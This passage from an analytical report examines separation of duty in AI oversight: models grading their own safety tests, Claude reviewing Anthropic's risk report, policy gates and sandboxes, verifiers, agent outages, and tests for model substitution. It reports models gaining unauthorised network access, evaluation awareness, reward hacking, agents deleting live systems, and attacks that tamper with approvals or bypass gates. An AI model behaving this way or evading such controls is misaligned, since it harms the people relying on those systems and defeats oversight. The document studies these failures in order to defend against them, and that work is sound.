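People did fill separate roles in the release decision. Specialist teams measured the model's dangerous capabilities, another team reviewed and criticised their report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision. This resembles the separation in a purchasing department, but they all worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and they all relied on measurements the model had helped produce.

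Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 went further and argued that the model was unable to undermine its alignment assessment, the set of tests for unintended aims, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. Keeping a model away from its own tests is also becoming harder. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

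Even an honest grader would not solve every problem with these tests. After reading the Claude 4 system card, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of a model during training and used the results to guide that training. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the released version will pass whether or not the underlying fault has gone. The developer is then using the same tests both to shape the model and to decide whether it is safe. A developer could avoid this overlap by using some tests only for the final decision.

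The model may also notice that it is taking a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The judge used readings of the model's internal activity, which can show what its written answer leaves out. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

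### Reading millions of transcripts

The best reason to use a model in safety work is the amount of material to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

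Anthropic found three of the cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic discovered them only while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. These transcripts contained the fourth case, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those at one minute each. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

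Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how many unknown ones the search might miss. A search that caught only half of all such cases would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The known cases may also be easier to find than others, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. If Claude sees nothing wrong with a certain kind of behaviour, it could behave that way in a test and also fail to flag the transcript in a review. Anthropic could estimate that risk by having people, or a different developer's model, read a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

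### Claude reviews the report on Claude

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

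Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest. It found the draft candid and largely faithful to the evidence but made three criticisms. One section was more reassuring than the full record justified. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude thought the company could have described it in general terms.

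Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

Claude's criticisms of the report are more useful than its praise. Anthropic's staff can look up whether evaluations leaked into training data, and the answer doesn't depend on who raised the question. They can check Claude's view that the report is largely faithful only by reviewing the record themselves. A model acting to protect itself, or one with the same blind spots as the models under assessment, could have given the same verdict. A developer benefits from letting a model look for faults in its own assessment, as long as nobody treats a lack of complaints as approval.

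### What outsiders checked

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its conclusions have not always matched the company's. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 with access to an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research and development. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

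The August report received two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the section that Claude had also reviewed. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Claude could search the company's messages and code, so the reviewer with the conflict of interest had much better access than the independent one.

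Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact what Jurkovic and colleagues wrote. It made no redactions, and they did not change any conclusions in response to its comments. Still, needing the subject's permission to publish makes a reviewer less independent.

METR had access to far more material for the second review, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published that finding on 5 November, almost three months after the report came out.

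## How can enforcement be kept out of the model's hands?

An outside reviewer such as METR can disagree with a developer, but a review prevents harm only if something blocks the actions the reviewer rejects. In the code-change pipeline, release-agent, another instance of Model A, is responsible for blocking them. The company can instead give this job to ordinary software that no instance of the model can alter or bypass.

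### Why an instruction is not enough

The easiest safeguard to add is a line in release-agent's prompt telling it to get approval before deploying anything. But release-agent would still have permission to deploy, so the safeguard works only if the model follows the instruction.

Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged each of 150 requested actions five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous actions.

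For that figure, Jing counted "ask for approval" as permission, because an agent working alone may end up granting its own request. A model that did what the prompt said could therefore count as having let the action through, so the figure is not a rate of disobedience. GPT-6 Astra never refused anything, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls. Fewer dangerous operations would go ahead in a company where a person answered those requests.

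The result shows how often the models left a dangerous action for something else to stop. They also asked about harmless tasks, Claude in 28.0% of calls and DeepSeek in 62.7%, which could train a busy employee to click "yes" without reading. Jing cites an OWASP standard that requires application code or a policy engine, never the model itself, to enforce access decisions.

### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

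Jing's alternative puts four roles between the agent and the computer's operating system:

1. The *planner* drafts an action. It can submit a structured request, with an operation from a fixed list and exact file locations, so that the next role doesn't have to interpret a free-form command.
2. The *policy gate* checks the request against a file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" refers the request to a person, and if nobody answers in time, the gate treats the silence as a refusal.
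3. The *executor* has the privileges needed to act. It checks the approval again and then runs the action.
4. The *auditor* reads the log of decisions and actions on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The gate is an ordinary program, so given the same rules and the same request, it makes the same decision whichever model drafted the request. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log, because it could otherwise loosen a rule and then act under it. Clark and Wilson's rule E4 is a similar restriction, which forbids certifiers to run what they certify.

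Each approval applies to the exact bytes of one file. When the gate approves a file, it records a digest of the contents. The executor recomputes the digest just before running the file and doesn't run it if the two differ. Each approval also works only once. The executor records its use directly, so a fault elsewhere in the system can't leave a used approval valid.

In the code-change pipeline, review-agent might approve a version that resends payments after ten seconds. If dev-agent then shortened the delay to one second, the digest would change and the approval would no longer apply. Because each approval can be used only once, if the company deployed the change and withdrew it a week later, nobody could deploy it again under the old approval.

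Jing added both protections after tests showed they were needed. The first version of the system checked only the description of an action, so it missed changes made to a file between approval and execution. In two of seven trials with altered files, the system deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven altered files ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%.

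Other developers are adopting similar protections. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions at the moment they take effect, cites a protocol that Microsoft accepted for its agent governance toolkit in September 2026. The protocol ties each approval to a particular action and blocks the action if the check fails.

A gate is useless if the agent can bypass it, as release-agent could if it kept its own deployment key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a way to keep such keys from agents. In a test of Corvic Security Vault, the agent named the service to call, and the vault made the authenticated call without giving the agent a reusable credential. The authors ran the test in their own account and acknowledge that someone must still decide which actions to authorise.

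### The 313-case test

Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. There were 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a dangerous action past the controls, 31 cases of tampering with an approved action or its approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file. Five of the 122 attempts could not run on the test computer, so the attack figures cover the other 117.

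| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tampering blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | – |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 2 of 27 cases |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 61.3% |
| All four roles, with the executor checking bytes | 30.8% | 90.3% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% |

Only the last two steps change one thing at a time. The byte check stopped most of the tampering that had previously succeeded. It made no difference to the attacks in the first column because they didn't alter an approved file.

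The final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox, which limits the files that the agent's programs can change. The gate has to recognise a dangerous action from the request, but the sandbox's limits apply however the agent words the request. Jing warns against crediting the four roles with this drop. A company that copied the roles without the sandbox should expect a result closer to 30.8%.

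The 7.7% is partly an estimate, because Jing used a simplified model of the sandbox to predict its effect. When Jing ran some of the attacks against the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could be assessed (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since the simplified model had predicted success in different cases. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. Jing ran 88 attacks both with and without the sandbox, and 45 failed only when it was on, while none failed only when it was off.

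The system refused six of the 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox then blocked them, mainly because the two controls had different lists of places where the agent could write. An administrator could probably avoid some of these refusals by making the lists match.

The deployed version also permitted 23.0% of the openly dangerous operations. This figure again includes requests that it referred to a person, so how many would go ahead depends partly on that person's answers.

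Jing alone designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran everything on a single Windows computer, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. Jing also excluded collusion between agents, so the test doesn't cover the arrangement in the code-change pipeline, where a second instance of the planner's model answers the gate's "ask" requests.

Running the system revealed four defects that design reviews had missed. One made the gate refuse every request of certain kinds, which looked like caution in the overall figures. Another made the log lose 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about four and a half times slower. A pipeline that uses the log to check who wrote a change cannot enforce separation of duty if the author's entry is missing.

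### Separating writing from running

*L3M* applies a memory-protection rule to agents. Many operating systems don't let a program write to an area of memory and also run code from it, so an attacker who writes code there can't run it. In *L3M*'s version, no party may both write and run the same bytes, and a third party approves them before they run.

For example, an agent can edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software, but only a person can approve it. The approval, which *L3M* calls a blessing, covers the digests of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. Any edit to these files cancels the blessing. The agent can't supply extra instructions when the build runs, so the build follows only the instructions the person read.

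Both *L3M* and Jing tie approval to exact bytes, but an *L3M* blessing remains valid until the bytes change, while Jing's approvals work once. A lasting approval suits a build that runs 50 times a day, because nobody has to reread an unchanged file before each run. Single-use approval is better for deployment, since a change that was safe in March may be unsafe in June even if its bytes are the same.

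*L3M* also splits a build into three stages. The first downloads public components but has no access to the company's private code. The second compiles that code and the third runs the result, both without network access. If a component turns out to be missing, the build stops instead of reconnecting.

The separation is incomplete because compiling a program can run code that the agent wrote. *L3M* acknowledges this and relies on a sandbox around the compiling stage. Both designs need a sandbox to cover what the division of roles misses.

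The code-change pipeline could adopt the rule by replacing release-agent with a short program that holds the only deployment key. The program would merge a change if its digest matched an approved one and the tests had passed. Dev-agent could no longer put its code into production by persuading another instance to deploy it. Review-agent would still run on Model A, however, and the program would act on its mistaken approvals as reliably as on its sound ones.

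### Verdicts that code computes

Ordinary code can also take over part of the reviewer's job. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models collect the evidence and a program works out the verdict, so no model can pass a piece of work directly.

The models fill six roles. One lists the claims in the finished work, a second turns the task into conditions the work must meet, and a third looks for missing or excessive conditions. A fourth proposes a way to check each condition, a fifth runs the check, and a sixth judges whether the check was sound.

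The model that sets the final conditions is given the task and some information about the starting files, but not the finished work or the author's account of it. This prevents the author from redefining success, for example as "the supplied tests pass". In the payment example, the model might set the condition that a supplier receives one payment even if the bank accepts the payment but sends no reply. Another model could then test dev-agent's code against a simulated bank.

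The program returns "refuted" if a required check conclusively fails. It returns "verified" only if every check succeeds with conclusive evidence, and at least some of that evidence comes from the delivered work rather than the agent's record of what it did. Checks that crash or cannot run lead to weaker verdicts.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of computing tasks with five recorded attempts at each. On 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The system received credit for choosing a successful attempt on 30 of these, compared with 24 when the same model scored each attempt instead. The counting may have favoured the system, because it earned credit whenever a successful attempt tied for first place, and ties are more likely with a few verdicts than with finely graded scores.

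On two of the tasks where it erred, the system verified failed work using checks that depended on what the agent had left behind. On two others, it read a condition too literally and refuted the only successful attempt. It could not run the decisive checks on the remaining two.

In one case, a submission had received full marks from the official tests on a task to write a fast program for a matrix calculation. The checking model tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the program's answer broke a condition stated in the task. Sun and colleagues call the submission reward hacking, though an honest numerical mistake would look the same. Anyone can use the saved input to repeat the failure without trusting the model that found it.

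However, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled all six roles. In the tested version, prompts told each role which tools it could use, and a sandbox backed up those prompts for the roles that handled evidence. The program did control the final verdict, but the separation between the roles partly depended on the kind of instruction that Jing found unreliable. If the instance that sets the conditions and the instance that looks for gaps both miss double payments, the program will compute "verified" from an incomplete list of conditions.

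OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), a worked example for programmers, has the same strength and weakness. By default, one model acts as manager, specialist and "independent" validator when reviewing possible security flaws. Python code checks that every suspected flaw gets exactly one specialist review and that the source files haven't changed.

The code also prevents the validator from dismissing a specialist's doubts. In the example, a program accepted login tokens without checking their signatures itself but sent them to another service for verification. The review did not include that service's code, so the finding had to stay marked "needs review". Only confirmed findings go into the instructions for fixing the program, which a person can review first. This safeguard does not help if neither the specialist nor the validator notices that a fact is missing.

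### What fixed rules cannot judge

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) use fixed checks, called *gates*, such as a test or a search for a required word. For questions no gate can settle, they use models, called *judges*. Their controller enforces the verdicts of both, so the agent can't treat a rejection as advice.

Afoud and Wu's pilot used a small model with eight billion parameters to answer questions that required several searches. Without the checks, the agent answered none of ten questions and kept going until it reached a limit. With the checks but no separate planning stage, it answered eight and declined the other two. Gates made eight of the nine corrections and needed no model calls. The pilot had only 47 runs, and Afoud and Wu could not fully separate the effect of the gates from other limits they placed on the agent's loop. Still, the results suggest trying fixed checks that take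 little compute before adding a second model.

A gate allows any mistake its rule does not cover. The change that resends payments edits a permitted file and passes the existing tests, so a gate like Jing's would probably allow it. The company can write a rule requiring every repeated payment to keep its original reference number, but only after a reviewer has recognised the danger.

Fixed rules are also poor at judging purpose. A gate can check that a supplier's new bank account number is the right length, but not whether the supplier asked for the change. Even where a rule exists, someone has to decide whether it fits an unusual case. These decisions need a person or a model, preferably one that doesn't miss the same problems as the proposer.

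*L3M* reserves review for actions that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. A reviewer model without tools reads the proposed action and the agent's reason for it, then calls the action safe or unsafe. The agent can proceed with a safe action, withdraw it or choose another method. If the reviewer calls the action unsafe, the agent can defend it. If they still disagree, a person decides. When nobody is available, the default is to reject the action.

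Software enforces this procedure, but the judgement may still come from the same model. The reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the agent's own model if the company hasn't set up a smaller one. If the reviewer judges an action "safe", it can go ahead without a person's approval. *L3M* therefore treats review as an extra defence and relies on its access limits to contain the damage.

The system can also limit how much a reviewer's answer influences the agent. In another *L3M* arrangement, an agent that needs information from an untrusted web page never reads the page. Instead, a program gives the page to a fresh instance that has no access to the project or the network, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply. The reply therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A hidden instruction on the page could still mislead the agent by changing the answer,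 but it could not pass the agent a new command.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, Kiro had chosen to delete and rebuild the system's environment.

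The newspaper said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one region, and no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. It also rejected the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

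Amazon and the newspaper disagree about how much the AI was to blame, but their accounts of the missing control are compatible. An agent acted with an engineer's excessive permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon is right that a person using another tool could have caused the same outage, which is a reason to apply the approval rule to the live system instead of to one tool's settings.

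Kiro's default request for authorisation would not have provided the second party, because it goes to the person using the tool. That person has already asked for the work and may share the agent's mistaken view of it. GitHub's rule for its coding agent avoids this problem by not counting approval from whoever requested the change.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This rule is narrower than requiring senior staff to approve all AI-assisted work. When outages in Amazon's retail business drew attention in March, the company said that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026).

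### Cost and compensating controls

Fixed checks are cheap to run. Jing's gate made no model calls, while the three prompted models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, and the most expensive cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest. After Jing improved the log search, finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took less than a millisecond. But someone still has to write the rules and deal with harmless tasks that the system refuses.

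Gathering evidence takes much longer. When Sun and colleagues attached their verifier to a working agent, the agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but took about ten times as long. They ran each task once in each condition and did not give the unassisted agent the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

Human review is limited by reviewers' time and attention. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer who said that people rely on AI so heavily that they stop reviewing the code. A company that requires human approval for every change may therefore log a second person's approval even though that person never assessed the change.

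Where full separation is too expensive, a company can use *compensating controls*, which reduce the harm from a bad action when no independent party is available to prevent it. For example, a shop owner with only one bookkeeper might have the bank statements sent to the owner's home. In the code-change pipeline, the options include the following.

| Control | How it helps | What it leaves exposed |
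|---|---|---|
| Automatic undo | The company can restore the previous code | Payments that the software has already sent |
| Disposable output folder | A test run cannot overwrite live files | Mistakes in the code that the company later deploys |
| No network access during tests | Test code cannot contact the bank or send out private data | What the software does once it is live |
| Cap on total payments | The loss cannot exceed the cap before someone checks | Losses below the cap |
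| Delay before payment | Staff have time to cancel a duplicate | Duplicates that nobody notices in time |
| Daily comparison with bank records | The company finds a fault within a day | Payments made before the comparison |

*L3M* uses the first three, and its undo function shows why a company needs to know exactly what a control can reverse. The system saves a file's contents before an agent changes them and can restore them later, but it cannot recall anything that has left the computer, such as a web request. The payment company could restore its old software in seconds, but it might still have to ask its suppliers to return the money.

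A small company could therefore let the pipeline change help pages automatically and rely mainly on undo for protection. For changes to the payment software, a person could read the few lines that control when money leaves the account, and a fixed program could enforce the cap. If the company can't afford even that review, a low cap and a daily comparison with the bank will limit the loss but won't prevent the first mistake.

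These controls also need protection from the agent. Nolan describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code both make and carry out changes to a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live system, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. A company that relies on backups should store them where neither the agent nor the account it uses can delete them.

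## How can role overlap be detected?

Separation of duty protects a company only if no single party can get around it. To check this, an auditor has to work out which accounts can cause a harmful outcome and whether any of them run on the same model. A list of permissions doesn't reliably show either. For example, release-agent may be the only account with permission to deploy, but if dev-agent can read a settings file that contains a copy of release-agent's key, dev-agent can deploy its own changes.

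### Who can bring about an outcome?

*AuthorityLens* measures authority by outcomes, such as reading a password file or deploying a program. For each outcome, the auditor looks for *minimal sufficient coalitions*, which are groups of principals that can bring about the outcome together but cannot if any member drops out.

For example, a bank might let a case handler request compensation for a client and let a payment reviewer approve it. Together they form a minimal sufficient coalition. If the bank also gives the handler direct access to the payment system, the handler can make the payment alone, so the pair is no longer minimal.

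The k-out-of-n check described earlier adds up the permissions in a system's records. *AuthorityLens* instead depends on inspecting the software and testing what each group can actually do, by any route.

The method produces three measures. *System Authority* is the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all. *Authority Separation* is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the outcomes that are achievable:

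m̄ = (sum of the smallest coalition sizes) / (number of achievable outcomes)

*Principal Authority* describes a single principal p. For each outcome x, let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes p. With n outcomes on the list,

a(p) = (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x)

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 for one that needs a partner, and 0 for one it cannot contribute to.

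The researchers drew up a list of 599 outcomes, including changes to files, accounts, databases and deployed software. They used it to compare 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. In Codex's Ask mode, the user approves actions that go beyond the agent's normal limits. In Auto mode, an AI reviewer approves them, and Full Access removes the approval step. Gemini's "model review" adds an AI reviewer to any confirmation already required from the user.

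| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need one principal | Need two | Need three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask and Codex Auto (each) | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build and OpenCode Plan (each) | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
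| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

The names of the modes are often misleading. Full Access lets Codex achieve only two more outcomes than Ask or Auto, but it also lets the agent achieve alone the 279 outcomes that required two principals in those modes. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files directly but leaves it the command line, which can also edit files, so the results for Plan and Build are identical. Gemini's Plan mode does remove the command line, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

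Adding an agent to a system is *authority replication* if the new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone, and *authority separation* if the outcome can't happen without the new agent. Codex can start extra copies of its main agent, and each copy has the same Principal Authority as the original, 0.764 in Ask and Auto. The original's score doesn't change, because the original agent needs a partner no more than before. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look around a codebase, can bring about every outcome that the main agent can.

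Gemini's reviewer has the opposite effect. In Yolo mode, where the user confirms almost nothing, the main agent scores 0.916. Turning on model review lowers the main agent's score to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450, because nearly every outcome now requires both.

A reviewer may also be able to act on its own. Codex's AI reviewer could bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes without the main agent, mostly by reading things. An auditor who lists it only as a reviewer would miss these abilities.

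These figures show what is possible in software versions from August 2026, rather than what is likely. Every outcome has equal weight, so a trivial one counts as much as a deployment. If the researchers missed a route, the true averages are lower than those in the table. They also counted every reviewer as a separate principal, regardless of how independent or careful it was.

### What if the reviewer is the same model?

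Counting every reviewer as separate matters a great deal in Codex's Auto mode, where the second principal is another AI agent. Suppose the main agent and the reviewer run on the same model, and the auditor groups accounts by model, as described earlier. The 279 outcomes that took two principals then take one:

by account: (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467

by model: (318 × 1 + 279 × 1) / 597 = 1.000

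Under that assumption, Auto mode has no more separation than Full Access. Ask mode keeps its average of 1.467 because its reviewer is a person. Gemini's Yolo mode with model review would drop from 1.993 to 1.013, the same as without the reviewer.

It is hard to establish whether the supposition holds for Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 30 April 2026) reported that the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, running in a separate model call. Two weeks earlier, according to the blog post *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026), a code change had replaced the fixed name "gpt-5.4" in Codex with "codex-auto-review", a label that can stay the same when the model behind it changes.

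OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer agent but does not name its model. A customer asked about the reviewer in the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, but the replies did not name the model either. In another thread, *Codex Analytics shows GPT-5.4 for most turns*, a customer who had selected GPT-5.5 asked why the usage page credited most of the work to GPT-5.4. Someone replied that the GPT-5.4 usage came from the automatic reviewer.

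OpenAI has therefore named the model once, in April, and does not name the current one in its documentation. A customer who ran Codex on GPT-5.4 at that time had the same model doing the work and reviewing it, so the average of 1.000 applies. A customer who chose GPT-5.5 had two models from one developer, so the average would be 1.467 if the auditor counts models and 1.000 if the auditor counts developers.

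The review still has some value despite an average of 1.000. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which the reviewer received 720 and rejected seven. On prepared tests, it missed 9.7% of cases in which the main agent went too far and 0.7% of prompt-injection attacks of three kinds. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the feature does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, which is one of the failures a second party is supposed to stop.

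### What deployment records can prove

A company checking its own pipeline for role overlap can start with its deployment records, but these usually contain only the name of the model it requested. The logs from Song's cross-model experiment, for example, give the requested model for each of the 540 reviews by GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but Song notes that this does not confirm which version the service ran.

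The model that answers a request may not be the one the request named. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests for a particular model) from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check of whether their answers matched the advertised model, and another three differed substantially from it. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

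Zhang and colleagues chose popular resellers, so 45.83% is not a rate for the whole market, and official services may be much more reliable. They also treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution rather than proof. A reseller whose endpoint passes could still switch models the next day.

Roles can overlap when a company pays for Model B as its reviewer but receives Model A. A supplier could rule this out by attaching a signed statement with a digest of the model's weights to each answer. If the digests for dev-agent and review-agent match, the two share a model. Different digests are much weaker evidence that the models are separate, because a single round of further training, or storing the same weights in a more compact form, also changes the digest.

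A signature also shows only who made a statement, which was the weakness of the signed test results in Salfeld-Nebgen's design. Special hardware could partly address this weakness. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor that can sign a statement about the software loaded into it, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the supplier's description of that software. Zhang and colleagues report that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluates this approach for hosted models. It works only if the supplier agrees to run the model in such an environment.

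### Comparing two endpoints

An auditor can check for role overlap without the supplier's help by sending the same questions to two endpoints and comparing the answers. Even two copies of one model can answer the same question differently, so the auditor needs many answers from each endpoint and a statistical test of whether both sets come from the same source.

Researchers developed most of these tests for customers who suspect that a supplier has swapped in a cheaper model. An auditor looking for role overlap worries instead that the same model is filling roles that should be separate, so each type of error has different consequences.

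| Error | For a customer who suspects a substitute | For an auditor who suspects role overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The test reports a difference, but the models are the same | False alarm about an honest supplier | The overlap goes unnoticed |
| The test finds no difference, but the models are not the same | The substitute goes unnoticed | False alarm about two separate models |

Finding no difference between two models is weak evidence of overlap by itself, because a test with too few answers will rarely detect a difference between any two models.

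The tests need different kinds of access. *Model equality testing*, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, needs only the text of the answers. It measures how many characters or tokens (words or pieces of words) differ between pairs of answers, and compares pairs from the same source with pairs from different sources. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs a local copy of the model that the endpoint is supposed to run. The auditor ranks each answer from the endpoint against about 100 answers from the local copy. If the endpoint runs that model, every rank should be equally likely.

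*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that suits role overlap better because it compares two endpoints directly. The auditor sends both endpoints the same prompt many times, each time requesting a single token and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test statistic is the average distance between the two sets of log-probabilities. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the endpoints at random and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than, say, 5% of shuffles, the test reports a difference. With that threshold, it should wrongly separate two identical endpoints about 5% of the time. However, many services do not return log-probabilities.

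All these tests compare services as customers receive them. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) defines the object under test as a model plus its version, numerical precision and settings. Two suppliers can run identical weights with different settings and produce measurably different text. The agents' instructions also change the text. If an auditor compares dev-agent with review-agent as they normally run, the test will show a difference because one writes code and the other criticises it. The auditor has to send identical requests to the endpoints behind them, without the company's instructions.

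### How often the tests are wrong

*API-TAIL* (2026) gives the most useful error rates, because its researchers tried to allow for honest differences in settings. The auditor again needs a local copy of the advertised model. For each answer, the test computes how improbable the text is for that model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, the negative logarithm of its probability. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model's own choices would have at that position. An ordinary answer from the model has a z near 0.

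An honest supplier's settings tend to shift every answer a little. *API-TAIL* corrects for this by choosing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, that centres the batch's scores on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If a substitute model handled some of the requests, it should leave a cluster of such answers. To set the limit on this count, *API-TAIL* runs the local copy under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and takes the highest count that honest use would normally produce.

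The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. To measure misses, they mixed answers from a substitute into answers from the advertised model. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B with typical user settings and 200 requests per audit, where the false-alarm rate was at most 0.2%.

| Substitute model | Missed when it wrote 5% of answers | Missed at 10% | Missed at 25% |
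|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 31% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside supplier | 81% | 31% | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The test easily detected another developer's model but could miss the previous release of the same model. How badly it missed depended on who served the model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help in the worst case. In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and settings, the test detected a substitute with a 10% share at least 69% of the time.

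The older tests did worse under these conditions. *API-TAIL* adapted model equality testing and the rank test to allow for the same range of honest settings, and neither caught a 10% share at all in the short-answer trials. Detecting a 10% share is harder than the task in a role-overlap audit, where review-agent probably runs entirely on one model. But the published rates stop at a 25% share, so they don't show how often *API-TAIL* would separate two endpoints that run wholly different models. Its temperature correction might also hide a shift that affects every answer.

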